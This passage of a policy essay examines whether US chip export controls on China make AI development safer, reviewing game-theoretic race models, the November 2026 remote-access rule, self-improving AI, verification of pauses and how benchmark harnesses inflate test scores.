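The more serious long-term objection is that the controls may bring forward Chinese self-sufficiency in chips, since a country that can't buy chips has more reason to make them. If so, the controls lengthen the lead now but shorten it later. Chinese analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, expect that a longer halt in Nvidia's sales would speed up the move to domestic chips. But one of them concedes that the gap between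 the best American and Chinese models could persist for quite some time.

Alexander thinks that China would build its own chip industry whatever Washington did. Beijing's 2026 restrictions on importing the H200 support him, since China could have bought those American chips. China's progress has been uneven. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times report. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found in 2025 that China's top developers still relied mainly on Nvidia, and that controls on chipmaking equipment made large-scale production more expensive.

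Enforcement has mattered at least as much as Chinese engineering. Heim reports that Huawei obtained about three million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy company, in breach of the controls. Together, the dies gave China about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100 chips. Estimates of what the controls have achieved so far therefore reflect imperfect enforcement.

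### Evidence from the November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule is the best chance yet to see what a cut in compute does. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is larger because rented chips sit in larger clusters than domestic ones. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

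The six months in the title measure how much later China's supply of suitable chips will reach a given level than it would have without the rule. In the article's model, each further tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. According to the article, the gap in capability is likely to be narrower than the gap in compute. If China lost a third of its compute, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24. By IFP's conversion, that would set China back about two months, or one month if drafting recovered half of the loss.

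Early reports suggest a larger disruption. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that the laboratory Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Tencent's president has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow.

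These reports are consistent with the smaller estimate. Most of them are forecasts, some from unnamed sources, and the laboratories that depend most on rented chips will be hurt more than average. A model that arrives three months late may also be better than the one originally planned, so the lag may grow by less than three months. But a large training run needs a large cluster, and a conversion based on total compute could miss the harm of losing that cluster.

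Whether the disruption lasts depends on enforcement. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and BIS will judge their requests case by case. The rule also exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems. ByteDance, probably the largest customer of the main Malaysian data centres, runs such a system to choose videos for its app's users. According to the Hindustan Times report, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are also thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, while smaller laboratories have much less to fall back on.

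Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to about nine months. If it does, the controls will be only part of the cause, because American laboratories were also tightening their defences against distillation at the time. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom Lin quotes, suggests how to tell the two causes apart. Blocking distillation should first affect the smaller updates between major releases, which depend on fine-tuning, while losing rented compute should affect the major releases, which require training from scratch. Moonshot relies heavily on overseas data centres, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. If the rule is the cause of the longer lag, Moonshot's next major model should be delayed more than DeepSeek's.

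## Whether the race has a finish line

Denying China chips may lengthen the American lead by a few months. The extra months lower the risk of disaster only if the leader can use them to finish something after which the danger passes, and Premise 2 assumes there is such an endpoint.

### Three assumptions in one

A finish line combines three claims about the world, and each could be true without the others:

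1. **Threshold.** At some level of capability, something becomes possible that was not possible just below it.
2. **Lasting advantage.** The first racer to cross the threshold gains an advantage that the second cannot undo by crossing later.
3. **End of danger.** Once the first racer has crossed, nobody else's system can cause a disaster.

The market hall had all three. Lighting the first stove won the pitch for the day, and the loser packed up without lighting one.

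If there is no threshold, the leader never finishes and has to keep being careful, but it can use up a six-month lead only once.

If winning the race brings no lasting advantage, the team that is behind loses little by coming second and has less reason to cut corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes full safety precautions once its lead is as large as the enmity between the teams, meaning how much each minds the other winning. A smaller prize lowers that enmity, so the race is safer and extending the lead adds less safety.

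If crossing the finish line does not end the danger, the leader's care protects the world only until the laggard's system arrives. Suppose the leader finishes with a safety level of 0.9, and six months later the laggard runs a system with a safety level of 0.5. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 45%. Making the leader perfectly safe would raise it only to 50%. This is why the risk in Gan's simulation was much lower when the first arrival ended the danger from both countries.

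In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues loosen the second claim by letting the prize be either a long-term strategic advantage or a short-term one that matters enough to drive an arms race. They keep the third claim in full, since a victory ends the game and the loser can't cause a disaster afterward. A laggard in their model also can't concede. It can stop deploying its technology, but it keeps learning and may still catch up. If it could drop out for good, a large lead might end the race before either side deployed anything dangerous.

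### A prize of variable size

Roussel and colleagues keep the threshold but let chance affect who reaches it and let the size of the prize vary. If both countries race, or both pause, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures technological uncertainty. What counts is the size of the lead relative to σ. The leader wins 62% of the time when Δ/σ is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Doubling it again, to 4, adds only another ten percentage points.

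A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 losing safely is as good as winning. A catastrophe is worth −C to each country, and C can be greater than 1. Enmity, as defined earlier, is then W/(1 + C). If a country in a winner-takes-all race puts C at 3, its enmity is only 0.25. It badly wants to win, but it considers a catastrophe far worse than losing.

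The table shows what the two countries do at different values of C when σ is 0.1 and a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The figures follow from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

| Winner's advantage, W | Lead, Δ | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Both race if C is below 1.6, both pause if it is above 8.9, and either can happen in between |
| 1 | 0.2 | Both race if C is below 1.4, only the laggard races from 1.4 to 3.6, and both pause above that |
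| 0.3 | 0 | Either both race or both pause if C is below 2.0, and both pause above that |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Only the laggard races if C is below 0.4, and both pause above that |

In a winner-takes-all race, a lead helps most when C is between 3.6 and 8.9. If neither country has a lead, both might pause, or both might race because each expects the other to. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too, so neither has to trust the other.

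A lead can also raise the risk of a catastrophe. If C is 2, two level countries could both pause, but a laggard that is 0.2 behind races while the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". The laggard wins 38% of the time, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 6%. That is higher than if both paused, but much lower than the 15% risk if both raced.

A lead matters less when the prize is smaller. When W is 0.3, two countries that are level can both pause at any value of C, and a lead mainly prevents racing out of mistrust.

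Greater uncertainty also favours pausing. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race are sure to pause once C reaches 2.2, instead of 8.9. In the model, σ measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is possible at all. But one country always wins in their formula, so it doesn't cover a race that nobody can finish.

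They conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each country's own interest, increasingly so as the winner's advantage shrinks and the perceived cost of losing control rises. They think the room for one is limited but growing. Their evidence is mostly open letters from researchers, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Little of this shows how Beijing sees the risk, and in the table the laggard's view of C often decides whether both countries pause. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded soon after taking office.

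Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the race in their model ends as soon as one country develops superintelligence, although in reality the loser might carry on and build its own. A careful winner would then have removed the risk from its own superintelligence but not the risk from the loser's.

### A prize many rounds away

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the finish line is a fixed number of rounds away and developers earn income along the way. In the main example, two developers share an income of 4 in every round, and the first to complete the last round wins 10,000. A developer that follows safety procedures pays 1 per round. One that ignores them pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast, which also earns it a larger share of the income. But it risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and it earns nothing from any round in which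 others discover what it is doing.

The table gives each developer's average payoff per round if the chance of a setback is 60% and the chance of discovery is 10%. The figures follow from the paper's payoff formulas.

| Length of race | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51 | 61 | 0.84 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

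In the short race, a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both end up with 31 when they could have had 51. In the long race, the finish line is so far away that the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round. That is too little to justify a 60% chance of a setback, so each developer does better by being safe whatever its rival does. With these numbers, the prize per round equals the income per round when the race is 2,500 rounds long.

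In short races, the result also depends on the risk of a setback. Two unsafe developers share the prize 1.5 times as fast, so they gain from both being unsafe if the risk is below 33%, where 1.5 times their chance of avoiding a setback is more than 1. If the risk is above 78%, developers learn to be safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they cut corners even though they would all be better off if nobody did, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this range. In long races, they find the opposite problem, that developers can be more careful than is good for them when the risk is low.

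Both developers start level in the model, so it does not show the effect of a lead, but it does suggest when a lead would matter. If powerful AI is close, the developer that is behind is strongly tempted to cut corners, and the leader needs a large enough lead to resist doing the same. If powerful AI is decades away and each year's products are very profitable, both developers already have reason to be careful. Han and colleagues add that talk about how close powerful AI is could change how developers behave.

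Their main version also assumes that only the unsafe developer loses from a setback, although they report the same pattern for short races when rivals share the loss. To find which behaviour spreads, they model a population of 100 developers who copy whoever is doing well. Two governments have no such population to copy, but the payoffs in the table do not depend on the copying.

### A race that never ends

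Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. Its two firms earn profits continuously, and no level of capability decides the race. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's does. Each firm's capability advances at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1.

Risk begins only when the more advanced firm passes the level that safety research has reached. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If a firm pauses, its existing system remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

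The model is simplest when the rate of disaster, or hazard, is a constant h at any distance above the safe level. Suppose the firms are tied and exactly as advanced as safety research allows. If both pace themselves by slowing to speed g, they avoid all risk, but their profits grow more slowly than if both raced, by (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing is better for both if h is larger than this difference.

A firm whose rival races regardless faces a harder choice. If it slows to g, it loses (1 − g)α of growth, because its own progress slows while its rival's does not. Slowing down is worth that only if h is higher still. These two comparisons divide the possible hazards into three regions:

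- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms never settle into pacing together for good.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In these equilibria, a firm's choice depends only on the current positions of the two firms and of safety research. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The next table uses those values and solves the model with a constant hazard, for a leader exactly at the safe level while its rival races to catch up. Once the rival catches up, both firms pace. Payoffs are per unit of the leader's current profit.

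| Lead | Payoff from pacing | h = 0.4 (racing pays 0.417) | h = 0.9 (racing pays 0.345) | h = 1.2 (racing pays 0.313) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | Races | Paces | Paces |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | Races | Paces | Paces |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | Races | Paces | Paces |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | Races | Races | Paces |

At a low hazard, the leader races however far ahead it is, so a longer lead doesn't make development safer. At a high hazard, it paces whatever its lead. In the middle column, a leader that is 0.2 ahead paces, but one that is 0.3 ahead races. This is awkward for chip denial, because extending the lead can make the leader start racing. Armstrong and colleagues' model has the opposite result.

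The leader's reward for pacing is that the rival will pace too, but only once the rival has caught up. The further ahead the leader is, the longer it waits for that reward, and meanwhile the rival's progress reduces the leader's profits. Fudenberg and Koh make the related point that the follower has a reason to race, because the leader would be less willing to wait for a slower follower.

Even a short lead does not guarantee pacing in the middle region, because racing is also an equilibrium there. Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans for a leader that is 0.1 ahead and expects its rival to race forever. Pacing until the rival draws level and then resuming racing gives the leader a payoff of 0.340, while racing from the start gives it 0.345. If the leader instead expects the rival to join in pacing later, its payoff from pacing is 0.370. The leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival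 to do, and it must be able to see whether the rival is keeping to the bargain.

A lead is most useful when the leader is already above the safe level and the hazard is high enough to make it stop. If the leader pauses, its rival catches up after a time equal to the lead, while safety research moving at speed g takes D/g to close a distance of D. A leader that is three months of full-speed work above the safe level, with safety research moving at half speed, therefore needs a six-month lead to pause alone until its system is safe. With a shorter lead, the rival catches up while the leader's system is still unsafe, and both then have to pause. If safety research is too far behind, neither will pause, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued.

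Both firms in the model have the same top speed, so the model can represent chip denial only as a larger starting gap. If chip denial also slowed the laggard so much that it could never catch up, the reward for pacing would never come, and the leader would pace only if the hazard h were above the upper boundary. Faster safety research has a more dependable effect. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper boundary from 1 to 0.8, so a leader facing a hazard of 0.9 paces at any lead.

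These results are for firms that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that they might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and note in another that firms that cared about the wider harm from a disaster would find it easier to pace. But a government that expected to be conquered if it fell far enough behind would face a finish line again, because it would not see its losses as a gradual decline in income.

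### Whether self-improving AI would create one

The strongest candidate for a real threshold is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces better ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a small lead might grow into a very large one before anyone else could respond. This resembles the contest with momentum that Goldstein and Salib describe.

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung take the possibility seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They think the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents are now crucial to building AI. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But they acknowledge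 that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which could slow progress.

The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) are more doubtful in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that self-improvement would give a durable lead only if it produced exponential growth, and that diminishing returns are normal in technology. They expect progress to run into limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, some of which China may find easier to overcome. They think rivals would soon catch up once the rivals' own systems began to improve themselves.

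This is partly right. Suppose the follower takes the same path as the leader, six months behind, and the leader starts out twice as capable.

- With steady growth, the leader gains the same amount every month. A year later it is only 1.33 times as capable as the follower, and the advantage keeps shrinking.
- With exponential growth, capability doubles every six months and the leader remains exactly twice as capable.
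- With accelerating growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the leader's next doubling takes three months, it is three times as capable as the follower by then, and five times as capable six weeks later.

Arbel and Tokson are therefore right that a lead fades if growth is slower than exponential. Self-improvement widens the leader's relative advantage only if growth is faster than exponential. In all three cases, though, the follower reaches any given level six months after the leader. Self-improvement can make that six-month lead far more valuable, but it does not by itself lengthen it.

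Epoch AI's measurements show no large and lasting increase in the Chinese lag, which is some evidence against the idea that American laboratories' lead in time is already growing. The measurements cannot rule out accelerating progress in AI capabilities, under which the difference in what the two countries' systems can do would widen even if the lag stayed constant.

The limits that Arbel and Tokson expect would also affect the case for chip denial. If self-improvement depends mainly on hardware, a country short of advanced chips would start later and progress more slowly. This would strengthen premise 1, even as the limits weakened premise 2.

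### What it would take to keep an advantage

Most advances in AI have spread quickly to competitors. Arbel and Tokson point out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 while revealing little about how it worked, and DeepSeek released r1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 itself helped competitors by showing that the approach worked and was worth pursuing. A leader that moves faster may therefore speed up its rivals too.

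They see little sign of a lasting commercial advantage either. Users can switch easily between models, and many care about cost and speed as much as intelligence.

Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. These leads rest on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that nobody can copy from a paper. This suggests that the United States and its allies may have a more durable advantage in chips than in models. But even a lasting advantage in chips would not end the race, because it would have to keep producing a lead in AI year after year, and the danger would continue for just as long.

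Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win a military AI race for good only by using a temporary advantage to disable its rival permanently. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy the rival's capacity for AI research and monitor it afterwards, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. These actions link the second and third parts of the definition, because each would make the advantage last and also stop the loser from building a dangerous system of its own. If the winner took none of them, the loser could continue developing AI.

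Whether AI would make such a victory possible depends largely on nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if superintelligence were behind them. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to attack with software. These arguments don't establish what a system far more intelligent than people could do, but anyone who plans on a decisive victory has to assume it could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

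Trying to reach a finish line would itself be dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States stay well ahead and then use its strength to establish an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not start a war to prevent this, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. They think preventive war is unlikely while superintelligence remains theoretical, partly because policymakers tend to dismiss it as science fiction. War would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly, so the danger would be greatest just before someone reached a finish line that could end the race.

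Arbel and Tokson's case is weakest on superintelligence. They grant that its strategic advantages could be enormous, and reply that deploying it before anyone knows how to control it would be reckless. That is a good reason not to race, but it does not show that the race has no finish line. It may show that a careless winner would not survive crossing it, which is the situation Armstrong and colleagues model.

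Racing is also dangerous even if there is no decisive prize, because governments will cut corners if they believe there is one. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has already argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably pursue the goals people intend. But a larger lead would end the danger only if the leader could finish, keep its advantage and stop everyone else. If there is no such prize, denying China chips would leave the United States ahead but unable to finish the race.

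### Whether China is aiming for it

A finish line affects a laggard's behaviour only if the laggard is trying to reach it. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China is not obviously talking or acting as though it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost the entire story of a race for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies with an interest in lighter regulation.

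They are not convinced that Washington has consistently raced either, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

There is evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's plan rather than a national programme, and executives have commercial reasons to make such announcements. But a government could start with its companies' work and take control later. Any government would also want to keep such a programme secret, so the absence of public signs is weak evidence that none exists. Rendall and colleagues' conclusion is a reasonable reading of what China has said and done openly, but China could be making preparations that nobody outside has seen.

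If they are right, denying China chips can do less for safety. A laggard that is not trying to reach the finish line has little reason to undercut the leader on safety, and competition from China already leaves American developers room to be careful. The policy could also change China's aims. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that there is one, and Arbel and Tokson expect each side to see the other's defensive investment as a threat.

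A supporter of the controls could answer that China's present aims matter less than how quickly they could change. If self-improving AI began to look achievable, China might decide within months to race, but new chip factories take years to build. A lead established beforehand would then be insurance. The case for establishing one depends on whether the controls make China more likely to race, and on whether the leader would have any better use for its extra months than reaching self-improving AI first.

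## Whether the racers can see who is ahead

Premise 3 is that the racers can see the gap between them, as the two cooks could. The rule that a leader takes more care when it is further ahead depends on this premise, because a leader can't respond to a lead it doesn't know about. Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model for teams that can't see the gap, and in those versions the actual lead has no effect on any team's safety level.

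### Three states of knowledge

In the first version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Suppose such a team considers cutting its safety level by a small amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the highest capability a team can have. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance at

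s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Every team chooses this level, however far apart the teams really are.

In the second version, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, this is x/(1 + e). A capable team expects to be ahead and can afford to be careful, while a weak team expects to be behind and cuts corners. Neither can respond to the gap, because neither can see it.

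The leader chooses Δ/e only in the third version, where all capabilities are public. The table compares the leader's safety level in the three versions for two teams, with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Lead, Δ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
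| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The lead is ten times as large in the second row as in the first. This increase cuts the leader's chance of disaster from 90% to zero when information is public, but has no effect in the other two versions.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

The next table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

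| Enmity, e | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest in every row when teams don't know who is ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this is always so. A team without that knowledge has less reason to take risks than one that knows it is weak or that a rival is right behind it.

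Private information is safer than public information in the first two rows because the conditions that produce a careless winner are rarer. When capabilities are private, the more capable team always wins, and it is careless only if it is weak. Its rival must be weaker still, so a dangerous race requires two weak teams. When capabilities are public, a race is dangerous whenever the two teams are close in capability, however strong they are. As µ rises, the chance of having two weak teams falls much faster than the chance of having two close ones.

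The order reverses in the bottom row, where teams are safer if they can see each other. Capability there matters so little compared with corner-cutting that any team that can't see its rival feels it could be beaten. In that case the winner's capability averages 0.33, which gives an average safety level of 0.22. If the teams could see each other, the lead would average 0.17, and dividing by an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.33. Visibility helps because a team that is clearly ahead can cut fewer corners when its rival doesn't much mind losing.

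### A lead that people only believe in

Chip denial may have an effect even when capability is hidden, although these results seem to imply otherwise. The US government announces its export controls, so both sides can take them into account without knowing the exact gap.

Suppose e and µ are both 1, neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and both know that a policy has reduced one team's capability by 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider handicaps, but their no-information calculation can be extended to this case. The favoured team then raises its safety level from 0.50 to 0.60, the handicapped team lowers its own from 0.50 to 0.47, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 46%. So chip denial can make the leader more careful even when nobody can measure the lead, provided the leader believes that the policy works.

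That belief can also be wrong. Suppose that in the earlier race with an enmity of 0.8, the leader commits to a safety level first, using its own estimate of the lead, and the laggard then responds knowing the actual lead.

- If the lead is 0.4 but the leader thinks it is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. The chance of disaster is 75%, when it could have been 50%.
- If the lead is 0.2 but the leader thinks it is 0.4, the leader chooses 0.50. The laggard undercuts it with a level just below 0.30 and wins. The chance of disaster is about 70%, slightly lower than if the leader had known the truth.

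A leader that overestimates its lead loses the race, and underestimating it makes AI development less safe for everyone. A leader unsure which of two estimates of its lead is right will choose the lower safety level if it thinks the shorter lead is more than 57% likely. Denying China chips could then double the true lead without making the leader any safer, because the leader would still be planning for a close race.

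### When the higher score does not always win

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask the same question about information in a race where luck matters. They keep Armstrong and colleagues' capabilities, safety levels and payoffs, and a state's score is still its capability minus its safety level. But a state whose score is higher by d now wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. As m grows, the probability approaches certainty, and the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues'.

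The table shows what two states do at different values of m when capability is public and enmity is 0.9. The figures come from solving the model's equations and are not in the paper.

| Decisiveness, m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety level of each state when level | Chance of disaster when level | Safety levels with a lead of 0.5 (leader, laggard) | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.5 |
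|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00, 0.85 | 5% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% | 0.63, 0.29 | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% | 0.50, 0.11 | 54% |

In the lower two rows, a visible lead makes the leader much more careful and reduces the risk. In the top row, it raises the risk slightly. There, two evenly matched states would both be perfectly safe, because cutting corners hardly improves their chances of winning. A state that knows it is behind cuts corners a little, and it still wins about a third of the time.

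Emery-Xu and colleagues average the risk over possible capabilities and compare the information cases. The no-information case is never riskier than the private one. Public information can be riskier or safer than private information, depending on m. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

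The switch happens because the two kinds of race respond differently to luck. States that can see they are close compete hard only while a small difference in score is likely to settle the race, and they quickly become more careful once luck counts for more. A weak state that can't see its rival responds much more slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore qualify Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, concluding that revealing capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive and enmity is high.

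They think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily to build one first. It later ran the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and others still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

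If AI follows the same course, visibility would help early in the race and do harm near the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence and similarly finds that verifying rivals' research slows the race during development but adds instability in the final "breakout" stage.

It is hard to say how decisive the present race is. More computing power improves AI models fairly predictably, which suggests a high m for the next generation of models. Nobody knows how much further work a decisive military advantage would take, which suggests a low m for the prize that matters most in premise 2. The racers' beliefs about m may matter as much as its true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous than necessary.

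### What earlier races suggest

The missile race of the 1950s shows how rivals can be misled when they cannot see who is ahead. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would think they were too far behind to catch up and would give way. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built up its own force instead, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Soviet leaders might have prevented this buildup by credibly revealing what they had, though a bluffing government has an obvious reason not to.

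Their other examples fit the model less well, and they illustrate the theory without testing it. They reasonably argue that the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a close race and made the United States hurry. They also say that South Africa avoided a race by hiding its nuclear weapons programme. But the superpowers already had nuclear weapons, so it is unclear what race South Africa would have started with them by revealing its own. The missile case is about how many weapons a country built, whereas the model is about how carefully it built them.

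The missile gap still resembles the current situation in that the United States was ahead but raced because it believed it was behind. The atomic bomb may be another example. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### Whether each racer can see the other slow down

A racer can know how advanced its rival is without knowing what the rival is doing now. A leader that wants to pause together with its rival has to know whether the rival has really paused, and it cannot learn that from a test score published last month.

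Fudenberg and Koh add this problem to their model of two firms that can race or pace themselves. In this version, a firm's internal model stays hidden for a fixed time, L, before the firm deploys it. A firm that has promised to pace itself can therefore race in secret for that long. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lasting advantage of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety research. A longer lag therefore gives firms more incentive to cheat.

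How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard, or rate of disaster. With a constant hazard and the values used earlier for this model, the boundaries between its three regions are 0.5 and 1:

- Below 0.5, no lag is short enough, because the firms would rather race anyway.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short. The longest tolerable lag is 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9.
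- From 1 upwards, they can sustain pacing at any lag, because racing is too dangerous even in secret.

Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the tolerable lag seven times as long. Only this relative change is meaningful, because the unit of time is arbitrary. Racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

In this version of the race model, a hidden AI system earns no profit and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. Real laboratories use their unreleased systems for their own work, and the evaluation organisation METR published a report in May 2026 on the risks of doing so. A secret lead may therefore be more profitable and more dangerous than the race model assumes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the laboratories could shorten the lag. For this to work between the United States and China,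 both governments would have to trust the evaluators.

*Racing to Ruin* models a related case in which two firms can stop for good and each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even if that could not happen with instant detection. The firm that stops first falls behind because its rival doesn't yet know and keeps going.

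Faster detection does not always help, though. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's willingness to stop, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Improving detection can then eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and the equilibrium returns only when detection becomes very fast. A modest improvement in monitoring between Washington and Beijing could therefore, in theory, leave both worse off. However, the same paper finds that firms with enough trust in each other are very unlikely to race forever.

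Denying China chips doesn't shorten any of these delays, and measures to protect the lead could lengthen them. An American laboratory that holds back its best model gives Chinese developers less to copy, which increases the lead. It also hides more of its progress, which makes it harder to verify a promise to slow down.

### What test scores reveal

Racers in 2026 can see a good deal of each other's released models. Anyone can download the leading open Chinese models, and outsiders can pay to use most of the American ones. But a model's test score also depends on how the tester runs it.

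ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, is an extreme example of how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the model scored 96.7% with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

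The choice of harness also distorted comparisons between models. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, though only the lower figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the gap was still very large. OpenAI had reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that Sol's scores tripled when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed.

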